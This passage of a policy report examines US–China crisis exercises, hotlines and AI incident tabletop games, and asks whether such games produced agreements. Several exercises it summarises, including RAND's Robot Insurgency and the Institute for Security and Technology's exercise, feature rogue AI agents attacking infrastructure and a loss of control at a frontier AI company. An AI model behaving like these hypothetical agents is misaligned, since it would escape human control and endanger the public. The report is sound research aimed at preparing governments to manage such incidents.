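Gao's friendship with Redfield had a small but visible effect. They spoke on 3 January, and Redfield told the US health secretary, Alex Azar, who had the White House informed. Chinese officials briefed the WHO the same day, and Wuhan had made its public announcement three days earlier, so Washington gained little time. The call on 8 January was more valuable. If the account is accurate, Redfield learned 12 days before the public that people were infecting each other. Gao became emotional during the call, but neither man warned the public.

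Redfield later told Congress that the scientists had "very good interaction", but that this differed from "the broader government level", according to the South China Morning Post's *US CDC had ‘very good interaction’ with China after coronavirus outbreak* (2020). For example, Redfield offered to send American experts on 4 January, and he and Azar repeated the offer in an official letter two days later, but no US CDC team went that month. Two American government scientists visited China in February as members of a WHO mission.

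Washington had also weakened its own contacts. A partnership set up after SARS had brought American doctors to work in China and helped train more than 2,500 Chinese health workers. In July 2019 the United States withdrew the last American doctor stationed inside China CDC. Current and former US officials think this deprived Washington of early information. They may be right about January, when an American doctor there might have learned more than Redfield could by telephone. In December a doctor there would probably have made less difference, since China CDC's own director had to learn of the cases online.

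Faster warnings alone would not have been enough. The Independent Panel found that most countries still failed to respond adequately after the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. It also found that countries' scores for pandemic preparedness were unrelated to how well they contained the virus. The United States, for example, had the highest score on one leading index.

China has since changed its laws and its exercises. Yang describes a revised infectious disease law, in force since September 2025, under which officials generally treat a disease of unknown cause as being in the most serious class from the start, and a separate law that gives some legal protection to people who report outbreaks. In 2024 the national disease-control administration told local authorities to prioritize exercises about clusters of unexplained pneumonia. Such a cluster is much closer to what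 happened in Wuhan than an infected traveller at an airport. It remains untested whether officials would now report one against their own interests.

### The health and disaster cases under the four-question test

None of these exercises is known to have led Washington or Beijing to commit to warning the other, so the answer to the first question is no. The Disaster Management Exchange produced at most an agreement to keep holding it. Event 201 and the Munich tabletops produced recommendations that their hosts wrote. The Tianjin guidelines are a written instrument of a kind, but no documents link them to an exercise, and the Chinese–Pakistani paper of 2016 suggests that similar guidelines would have appeared without one.

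COVID-19 makes the fourth question unusually easy to answer. The crisis came ten weeks after Event 201, while one of its players still held the post that mattered most. The two governments had no instrument from an exercise to use, and relied on the WHO and on a friendship not known to have come from Event 201. This is a harsh test, because the exercises were mostly about other things. Players rehearsed the response to a danger that everyone already knew about, whereas the worst delays in Wuhan came earlier, among people who had reasons not to report the outbreak. An AI exercise that began with both national teams already informed would miss the same stage. Its organisers would need someone to play the company or local agency that discovers the problem and is reluctant to report it.

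## US–China military crisis games and hotlines that went unanswered

The US and Chinese militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use the link, but China's defence minister refused the call. This failure differed from the one in Wuhan, where information stalled inside the city, because American officials knew whom to call and had the equipment to do it.

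Swaine (2024), in *Avoiding the Abyss*, counts nine major political-military crises between the United States and China since 1949. American institutes have run several games about what the next one might look like. Some had no Chinese players, and in the others the Chinese players were often reluctant to say what Beijing would do.

### Games in which Americans played China

CSIS, the Washington think tank behind the 2011 cyber games, also ran simulations of three military crises in Asia, each with a team representing China. But CSIS's *Crisis Simulations* lists senior American experts and former officials as players and mentions no Chinese players, so the simulations appear not to have been joint exercises.

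The first game, in November 2012, lasted two days and began with the sinking of a South Korean navy ship. An American team and a China team had to respond, while the control team played both Koreas and Japan. The two teams then received information suggesting that North Korea's leadership was divided and that some of the country's nuclear material was unguarded. They agreed to share intelligence throughout the crisis and to coordinate humanitarian relief if North Korea became unstable.

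The two teams still misread each other. Each assumed the other had considerable influence over its Korean ally and would restrain it. The China team sent North Korea subtle signals that the American team often missed, and the China team underestimated how much the fear of loose nuclear material would drive American decisions. The American team repeatedly overestimated its ability to persuade China to act jointly.

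In the second simulation, in July 2014, a Chinese fishing boat collided with a Japanese coastguard ship near islands that both countries claim. A Japanese sailor died, and the coastguard detained 13 fishermen. The third, in November 2015, concerned Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea where about a dozen Philippine marines live on a ship that the Philippines deliberately grounded in 1999. According to CSIS, players in both games used diplomatic and military moves to pursue their interests and calm the crisis. CSIS gives detailed findings only for the Korean game.

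Games like these can expose a country's own assumptions. The War on the Rocks commentary *Crisis Management Needs a Makeover*, which uses the East China Sea game as an example, argues that American planners may no longer be able to settle a crisis by sending aircraft carriers. In a game described in Brookings' *Simulation of a Crisis in the Taiwan Strait*, American contacts with Japan increased the pressure on the Chinese leaders, mainly because the leaders could not tell whether the contacts were benign or hostile. American calls to allies during an AI incident could have the same effect.

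A tabletop exercise with actual Chinese players on a similar Korean scenario went quite differently from the CSIS game.

### Tabletops in the Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue

From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts, officers and officials held a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons, usually meeting twice a year in Beijing and Hawaii. A Pentagon agency paid for nearly all of it. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran it for most of that time with the US Naval Postgraduate School and two Chinese organisations, one affiliated with the PLA and one with the foreign ministry. Santoro and Gromoll review the whole series in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020). Both attended many of the meetings and Santoro helped organise them, so they know the dialogue well but are not neutral.

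Chinese participants at first vetoed crisis management as a topic. They later agreed to study a nuclear crisis, and both sides thought players would have more freedom if the tabletop exercises used invented countries or other nuclear powers, such as India and Pakistan. The players discussed attacks on satellites, the danger of keeping nuclear and conventional weapons together, and how putting nuclear forces on alert could tempt an opponent to strike first. Santoro and Gromoll found that role-playing in small groups got Chinese participants to speak more freely, though they remained more reserved about escalation than about other subjects.

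*U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2013) describes a meeting on Maui in June 2012 at which Chinese participants invoked China's declared policy of no first use of nuclear weapons so often that it impeded any concrete discussion of a hypothetical crisis. They also said that China would answer even a limited nuclear attack by launching every weapon it had left, which made it hard to discuss intermediate steps. The organisers had put South Asia's recent nuclear developments on the agenda so that the two sides could discuss escalation in a crisis that did not involve them.

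Another tabletop exercise dealt with a collapse of the North Korean government. At a critical point, when the players representing China's leaders had to say what China would do, they instead asked what the United States would recommend. They explained later, in confidence, that Beijing would have trouble with North Korea if the North Koreans learned that China was discussing their government's collapse with the Americans. They added that any American intervention would need limited aims, as in the 1991 Gulf War, and could not seek to change the regime.

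The Americans playing China in the CSIS game had agreed to share intelligence during a similar crisis. Actual Chinese participants would not state a position, for a reason that does not appear among CSIS's findings. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Americans playing China may portray it as too cooperative. The most useful information came out after the game, so an organiser who recorded only the moves would have concluded that China had no answer. The players had one but did not want to give it in the room.

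The dialogue also exposed at least one dangerous mistake. Some Chinese participants thought destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it, because American forces depend on the satellites and would have to back down. The Americans replied that such an attack would greatly escalate the conflict and could in some circumstances justify a nuclear response. The Chinese side seemed incredulous, and both sides then took the subject more seriously.

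In June 2014 the group met on Oahu, a few weeks after the hacking indictments. Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs found the meeting less tense than the Americans had expected (*U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VIII Report*, 2014). Participants discussed possible agreements that the organisers had worked out beforehand with officials on both sides, including advance notice of certain missile tests and pledges not to be the first to use nuclear weapons or to attack in space or cyberspace. Both governments routinely received briefings on the results, but the Chinese participants saw little chance of official talks on these subjects.

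The dialogue never led to official nuclear talks, one of its main goals. The American side suspended the series in 2019. Beijing still refused to move to Track 1, the Chinese hosts had been unable to hold the 2018 and 2019 rounds in Beijing, and the Chinese participants in Hawaii had become more junior. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, writes that participants mostly explained their positions and rarely tried to solve problems, except occasionally at tabletop exercises. Santoro considers it impossible to say whether the dialogues brought official talks closer. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, had advised Americans to continue such dialogues without expecting too much of them.

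Cooperation was easier on nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from theft and terrorism. A nuclear security training centre opened in China in 2016 as a joint initiative with the United States. Santoro and Gromoll report that joint work there had slowed considerably by 2020, and they do not link the centre to any tabletop exercise.

A newer unofficial dialogue covers "fail-safe" measures, which guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. NTI (2026) reports constructive meetings in 2024 and 2025 and plans for a third in Beijing around October 2026. As with loss of control over an AI agent, each government can discuss its safeguards without saying how it would fight the other.

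### The official links

Washington and Beijing built up their official crisis links separately from these games. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces these links and the disputes that preceded them.

| Date | Arrangement | Preceding dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (January) and a secure telephone line between the two presidents (announced in April) | Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996 |
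| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link between the two defence establishments | Chinese anti-satellite test and China's refusal to let US Navy ships shelter in Hong Kong, both in 2007 |
| 2014 | Two non-binding memoranda, one on giving notice of major military activities and one on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air | US indictment of PLA officers for hacking |
| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Quarrels over COVID-19, expelled journalists and the closure of China's consulate in Houston |

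The maritime agreement provides for regular talks about safety at sea, and some experts now want a similar agreement for AI. The two militaries had chosen the Defense Telephone Link to carry notices under one of the 2014 memoranda, and in 2015 they added video to it.

By the four-question test, these instruments cannot be credited to the crisis games. No known document links any of them to a game. Beijing has repeatedly been willing to negotiate on communications after a confrontation as a way of repairing relations, which is enough to explain the instruments' timing.

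### Calls that Beijing did not take

The presidential hotline was about a year old when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended military contacts.

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 intelligence aircraft and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador in Beijing and a retired admiral, tried to call the foreign ministry, but it took 12 hours to respond.

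In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. Its crew acknowledged the radio messages asking for the drone back but ignored them. During House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach their Chinese counterparts.

The balloon appeared over the United States a few months later. China described it as a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course, while Washington said it was for spying. Austin called after the shootdown, but Wei Fenghe, China's defence minister, would not speak to him. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials had understood the Defense Telephone Link to be meant for this type of incident.

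The link did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officials feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the American election, and Milley used it to reassure his counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland partly credit Track 2 contacts, who had passed the Chinese concerns to the Pentagon. The four-question test would not capture this benefit, but the contacts came from long-standing dialogues, and nobody has traced them to a game.

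Only the balloon case is clearly a refused call on the military hotline, though accounts of "unanswered hotlines" often group it with the other episodes. The 2001 call came from an ambassador, seven years before that hotline existed, and the 2016 messages were sent by radio between ships. The cases show a consistent Chinese preference for waiting, whichever channel the Americans used, but not that the equipment failed or that a better telephone would have helped.

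### Three explanations for the silence

Many Chinese strategists think that hotlines reward risk-taking. In Freeman and McFarland's phrase, Beijing sees them as "seatbelts for speeders". American aircraft and ships operate close to China's coast, and if a phone call can limit the damage from a collision, American commanders have less reason to stay away. Agreeing on procedures for such encounters also seems to accept the Americans' right to be there. Some Chinese writers add that a crisis is a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick, reassuring answer would waste.

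A second explanation is that the officials who receive a call have no authority to respond. In the Chinese system, orders flow down more easily than information flows up. An officer who talks to the Americans before the leadership has settled its position risks saying something wrong and being accused of being under foreign influence. The leadership may need days to consult everyone involved, and officials are safest saying nothing until then.

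The third is suspicion of American motives. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes Chinese fears that Washington is working to track China's missile submarines and mobile launchers and to intercept any missiles that survive a first strike. A government with these fears has reason to keep its procedures secret, since a frank conversation might reveal how its forces operate. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the weaker power cannot safely be as open as the stronger one. Beijing also tends to see talk of hotlines as a distraction from what it considers the real source of instability, American refusal to respect its political system and core interests.

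These explanations overlap, and the evidence for them is mostly Chinese writings and a handful of incidents, though the incidents help to distinguish them. Lack of authority could explain the 12-hour wait in 2001, when the ministry did eventually respond. It cannot explain 1999, when China's top leader himself refused the call, and it is a poor explanation for the balloon case, because the defence ministry gave a political reason for refusing. In 2020 the Chinese side took the call even though the same system was in place and relations were bad. Beijing may have done so because it feared an attack and wanted to hear from Milley, whereas in 2023 it probably expected a complaint.

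Swaine's *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance* finds shortcomings in how both countries handled past crises, including those of 1999 and 2001. A joint exercise designed only to teach Chinese officials to answer the phone would ignore the American shortcomings, and those officials would probably see that it was one-sided.

### What an exercise could change

An exercise is most likely to help when officials lack the authority to answer, because that problem is partly procedural. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text-based hotline on which an official could acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. The acknowledgement would commit nobody to a position, so a fairly junior officer might be allowed to send it.

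A control team could test this idea by running the same episode twice. In the first run, an American message arrives in Beijing at two in the morning, and the Chinese team has to work out who may answer and how long approval would take. In the second run, the duty officer is allowed to send a fixed acknowledgement at once. In the debrief, the American team would describe what it concluded and what orders it gave while waiting in each run. The official 2016 cyber tabletop exercise had a related aim. Only the Chinese leadership could give a real duty officer this permission, so at least some of the players would need a way to take the proposal to it.

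An exercise could change some of the beliefs behind the seatbelt argument. Chinese players who think silence gives them leverage might reconsider if they saw the American team treat it as a sign of an attack. The exchange about satellites shows that participants can discover such a mistake by talking to the other side. But if the American team became more cautious when nobody answered, the Chinese players would have good evidence that silence works. No game would remove the objection that hotlines help to legitimise American patrols, because that is a dispute about where American forces should be.

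This objection might be weaker for AI incidents, which can happen without either government intending them. Each government could still suspect that an incident channel would encourage the other country's companies to release riskier agents. An exercise would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out whether officials think this.

Suspicion of motives is the hardest to change. During the dispute over THAAD, an American missile defence system stationed in South Korea, China declined an official technical briefing. Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue received an unofficial one and asked detailed questions, which suggests that they had studied the system closely. In 2017 they were still unconvinced that it posed no threat to China. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the participants needed three to five years of regular meetings to build enough confidence for frank discussion, and even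 then their suspicion remained. A single exercise is likely only to reveal such suspicion, but it can still show those drafting a notification protocol which questions the other side will take for espionage.

### The commitment of September 2026

Shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two countries were discussing better military communication channels. At the end of the visit, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to set up the AI incident channel. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two militaries were to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

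The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, who oversees China policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international cooperation led the Chinese side. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which reproduces the American account, reports that they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Americans call these talks annual, but the two sides seem to have missed some years. They set up the group in 2020, and Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that the Chinese defence ministry counted this as the fourth meeting.

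The memorandum was still unsigned in mid-November. The Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the talks. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called relations generally stable (China Military, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

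Another telephone line would add little to what the two militaries already have. The memorandum would be more useful if it set a time limit for acknowledging a message and named the officers who may acknowledge it without waiting for a political decision. The working group could rehearse both provisions before anyone signs them.

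## Exercises on AI incidents held so far

American and Chinese experts have simulated AI accidents together in Track 2 meetings for several years, though few details are public. Americans have held many more AI games among themselves, often with some players representing China, and have published more about them. The joint exercises are better evidence of whether one government would believe the other's explanation of an accident.

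### The Green-Land and Blue-Land role-play

In one tabletop role-play between two countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot. The first country had to show that it had not intended the attack and that an algorithm had gone wrong. A former senior US official who had long taken part in the US-China talks described the exercise anonymously in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, shortly before the 2024 round.

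According to the official, the participants soon recognised that in a relationship this tense, "nobody's going to believe either side". Each government would assume that the other had meant to kill its pilot. The weapon's owner could hope to prove otherwise only if it had done extensive work on safety standards and technical openness before using the weapon.

A government can send an explanation over an AI incident channel within minutes, but the message cannot supply the evidence for it. In the port case, the government explaining why the cranes stopped would need test results and activity logs that the other side already knew how to read.

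The official called the exercise an "eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to agree on broad principles and now saw that they would have to discuss details. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the talks around 2020. He said the two sides had at first misunderstood each other about what a lethal autonomous weapon was. They understood the difference only after both had written down their definitions.

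The group went on to draft standards for testing AI weapons, which the Americans hoped to finish in Thailand. One part covered investigations after an accident. The official doubted that either country would let the other's investigators in. But a common standard might give the injured country some reason to believe that the other would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

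The discussions could be rough. When the group turned to acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was acceptable, and he asked, perhaps jokingly, if the result would be "one dead American".

This account comes entirely from the American side, and mostly from one person with a reason to present the talks as worthwhile. The date of the role-play and the number of players are not known. The group was already working on a code of conduct for autonomous weapons around 2020, so it might have moved on to details without the role-play. Neither government is known to have adopted the testing standards.

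### Scenarios in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

More is known about the dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since October 2019. It had met 11 times by January 2025, when members from both countries described their work in a public webinar. Brookings published the transcript as *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

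Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote many of the scenarios. They began as simple hypotheticals, meant to move participants off their prepared positions. The subjects included the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons, AI-enabled disinformation and the connection between AI and nuclear use. The organisers were unsure whether the group was ready to discuss nuclear use, but they included it in their first attempt and found that the group was ready.

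Once the two sides could meet in person, they also played games in which Americans and Chinese on the same team dealt with the danger of escalation after an AI-enabled mistake in a conventional war. Schneider took care that no scenario revealed which country's system had failed.

Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai who took part, remembered that nobody wanted events to get out of control. Almost everyone stressed the need for a "human in the loop", a person who has to approve what the system does. The agreement was probably sincere, but it was easy to reach because players on mixed teams, unlike the Green-Land players, did not have to defend their government's excuse or decide whether to believe the other's. An organiser could start with mixed teams, so that everyone understands the danger the same way, and then split the players by country for the accusation and the reply.

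Schneider said that the games also revealed disagreements and misperceptions, but she gave no examples. The two delegations took turns proposing scenarios, and she learned a good deal from how the scenarios differed, because each side tended to write about the dangers it feared most. Organisers can learn what each side fears with little effort by asking both for a scenario before either has seen the other's.

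Some of the most useful preparation was done in writing, outside any game. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, recalled that before the early rounds each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. If each country thinks the other does not understand these failures and will not guard against them, both have a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up. A memo from the other side that describes the same failures weakens that reason.

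The members published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thought this privacy, along with dinners and side conversations, helped build trust, and that friendships from the early meetings kept the group together during the pandemic, when it could meet only online. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has attended from the beginning, thought the dialogue had met its original aim of building understanding among the experts. But she said political tension had limited its progress and new sanctions made meetings harder.

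The dialogue's clearest product is a pair of glossaries, for which the American and Chinese experts each wrote their own definitions. The five official nuclear powers published a joint list of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks, and this encouraged the group to try something similar for AI. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared on 30 August 2024, and the teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

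Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the terminology, said the aim was to find out why the two sides understood a phrase such as "meaningful human control" differently. For a notification protocol, they would also have to agree on one meaning. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, another member, called for a shared definition of the phrase so that the two governments could not use identical words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

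Members from both countries would like to do more. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* contains a proposal by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and replies from three other members. Sun Chenghao recommends joint crisis simulations to increase transparency and reduce suspicion, and suggests that they could cover accidental escalation along land borders or in disputed waters. Colin Kahl, the head of the American delegation, recommends that the two countries draw up a common list of AI failures and incidents and standardise how they communicate when an AI-enabled military system does something unintended.

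### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a Brookings commentary, credits five years of discussion in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with laying the groundwork. The commentary offers no evidence for this, and Brookings is one of the dialogue's two hosts. If the claim is right, the dialogue achieved more than any of the nuclear or cyber exercises with China.

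The statement is an instrument only in a loose sense. It concerns how each government makes its own decisions and does not require either government to tell the other anything.

The only people known to have linked the dialogue to the presidents' endorsement of human control over nuclear launches had a stake in the dialogue. In the Brookings webinar, Kahl made the link cautiously, saying that human control had emerged as an area of agreement in the talks and that the members were proud when the presidents endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation supports the dialogue, went further and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The glossary is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the teams had published it less than three months before the Lima meeting.

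The dialogue did have a way to reach the government through Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy earlier in the Biden administration and so probably knew some of the officials who prepared the summit. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that former officials usually "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues. The same participant thought that AI probably would not have been on the agenda of the presidents' 2023 summit without Track 2 talks. This is plausible, but it too comes from someone who took part, and the Thailand talks may have belonged to a different series. No known memorandum, draft or negotiator's account links the 2024 statement to the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings. Even if one did, the influence might have come from the memos or ordinary discussions rather than the scenarios.

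It is harder to say whether the presidents would have made the statement anyway. The idea could also have come from the two governments' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva that May. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), those talks made no meaningful progress. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. This makes it somewhat more likely that unofficial contacts helped. On the other hand, the principle was easy to accept, because each president promised only to keep a power he already had and neither had to reveal anything about his forces. Two leaders who wanted something to agree on could have thought of it without help.

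The principle is not known to have played a part in any crisis, but outsiders would have trouble telling if it had, because a government cannot easily prove that a person made a particular decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose work AsiaOne cites, considers the statement an important point of agreement. She also sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The idea has outlasted Biden's presidency, since Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on something similar in November 2026.

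The dialogue may well have made the 2024 statement easier to reach, but on present evidence the statement is not a follow-on agreement. The same caution applies to the AI incident channel, which the two governments agreed to set up about two weeks after Jiang published a proposal for a military AI hotline.

### Games without Chinese players

The Hoover Institution has run AI crisis games since 2023. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas describe a series that ran from August 2023 to November 2024 in *AI GONE AWRY Game*. Players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension between the United States and China over Taiwan grew. A player briefing from the Hoover Institution (2023), dated the day the series began, describes a fictional crisis between the two countries in 2026 and asks players to complete a survey before they start.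 Such a survey lets researchers check whether players' choices came from the game or from opinions they already held.

A journalist's account, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes a Hoover game held in a Washington conference room in the autumn of 2025. China specialists and political staffers from both American parties played China's military leaders. An AI-enabled defensive system caused a crisis over Taiwan to escalate out of control, and the players came to the brink of all-out war.

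In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, ran an exercise alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. It dealt with a possible loss of control at a company building frontier AI, an incident closer to the port case. Some players represented American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented China. They received ambiguous intelligence about the company. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and learned that China might have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities.

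The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that the teams struggled to verify the intelligence, contain the system and choose a proportionate response. One player, Peter Huang, concluded that the government had "no plan, no manual" for such events. The published account does not include the teams' moves, so it is better evidence of what worried the players than of how such a crisis would unfold.

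In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players acted as the president's senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND, the AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs. The players favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many also thought the government might find it nearly impossible to respond effectively if the agents really had acted alone and spread so widely.

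If Chinese officials had been playing, the Americans could have asked them what they knew. With no real Chinese team, the exercise could not show whether a prompt answer would have settled the question of blame or been one more claim to check.

The players' existing beliefs mattered in RAND's other exercises too. In the exercise that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, some players thought that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage. They wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* describes an exercise on AI-enabled biological weapons in which recommendations depended on how much players thought AI changed the threat. Organisers of a joint exercise should probably ask players about such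 beliefs beforehand. Otherwise, participants in the debrief may attribute a disagreement about technology to the players' nationalities.

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to build advanced AI, typically has four teams representing governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the exercise's developers found that companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. In the game, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In a real AI incident, a government might receive false reassurance from a domestic AI company and pass it on to a rival that was already deeply suspicious.

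An exercise at Red Horizon, a crisis-simulation programme for senior leaders, shows that one team's AI incident can stay hidden from the others. The Davis Center's *Race Against AI* describes the 2018 edition, which had American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams. An AI incident on the American side nearly caused a nuclear war in the simulation, and a wargame specialist deactivated the last American weapon with about five seconds to spare. The other teams spent the afternoon negotiating and did not learn of the incident until the debrief. The team names do not show whether any Chinese or Russian nationals took part. But a control team could turn the episode into a test by giving one side an incident that the other cannot see and recording when, if ever, the first side warns the second.

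European officials have started to rehearse as well. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. A government could usefully hold such a session before it holds a joint exercise with a rival.

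### What one-sided games cannot show

If an American playing a Chinese general rejects Washington's explanation of an accident, observers learn only that an American expects China to reject it. The two exercises on a North Korean collapse suggest that such expectations can be very wrong.

Scenarios about AGI may contain a similar error. In the Brookings webinar, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, and Dong said that many Chinese companies cared more about practical systems that would soon make money. But Xiao described a fierce debate in China, and Dong said that many Chinese experts thought breakthroughs were possible within five years. These remarks date from January 2025, and opinions may have changed since. Still, an American who writes a scenario in which Beijing races for AGI whatever the consequences could be giving the China team an American view of the race. Chinese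 co-authors could object before play began.

Some researchers have tried using AI in place of the missing rival. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game about an Arctic crisis with defence attachés from NATO countries. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) explains that the game tested whether an AI system could credibly simulate a state's behaviour. The attachés could judge whether the AI's moves looked plausible, but not whether a real government would make them. An AI opponent also could not explain in confidence afterwards why a real government had stayed silent, as the Chinese players did in the North Korea exercise.

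A game played by only one side also has no effect on the rival's officials. The Green-Land role-play, by contrast, seems to have changed what its Chinese participants were willing to discuss.

One-sided games are much easier to repeat, though, so organisers can run them as experiments. In early 2023, CSIS ran a set of crisis games as a randomised trial, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and the organisers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. A joint exercise with a dozen participants who were hard to recruit cannot be split into groups like this. Its organisers could first test their injects on players from one country and keep the ones that change decisions.

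The Hoover Institution keeps its game materials in an open archive so that others can run or modify them, according to its *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative*. A Chinese institute could therefore run the same Taiwan scenario with Chinese players on both teams. If the two institutes then exchanged results, each could compare how its players had portrayed the other country with how that country's own players had acted.

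## Choosing participants and deciding what each side may reveal

A joint exercise can fail, as the 2024 Geneva talks on AI did, if the organiser invites people who want to discuss different subjects. The organiser also has to settle beforehand what participants may tell each other.

### Which track to use

| Track | Authority | Candour | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Players can change procedures and draft agreements | Low, because the other side will treat every answer as policy | Almost none |
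| Track 1.5 | Officials can take results home but commit nobody | Moderate, and better in small groups | Partial, since the officials attend unofficially |
| Track 2 | None, except through contacts in government | Usually the highest | High |

Deniability is useful because a government may want to know how its rival would react to an admission before making one. A retired official can say, "Suppose our company lost control of the agent," and see how the other side responds. If a serving minister said it, the other side would report it to its capital that evening. But deniability also gives the rival less reason to believe an assurance, since the government could later disown it.

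The choice of track also affects how realistic the results are. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a poll of seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety work. They scored twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about almost everything. The sample was tiny, with thirteen people from one former diplomat's network, but an organiser who relies on Track 2 regulars should probably ask a former negotiator to read the scenario and say what a government would refuse.

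Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, argues that nothing can replace direct contact between governments, even if it starts modestly. Unofficial groups can prepare for it. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe quiet talks in Shanghai and Beijing where they tested frameworks and looked for common ground on loss of control. As former US officials, they know what a government needs from such talks.

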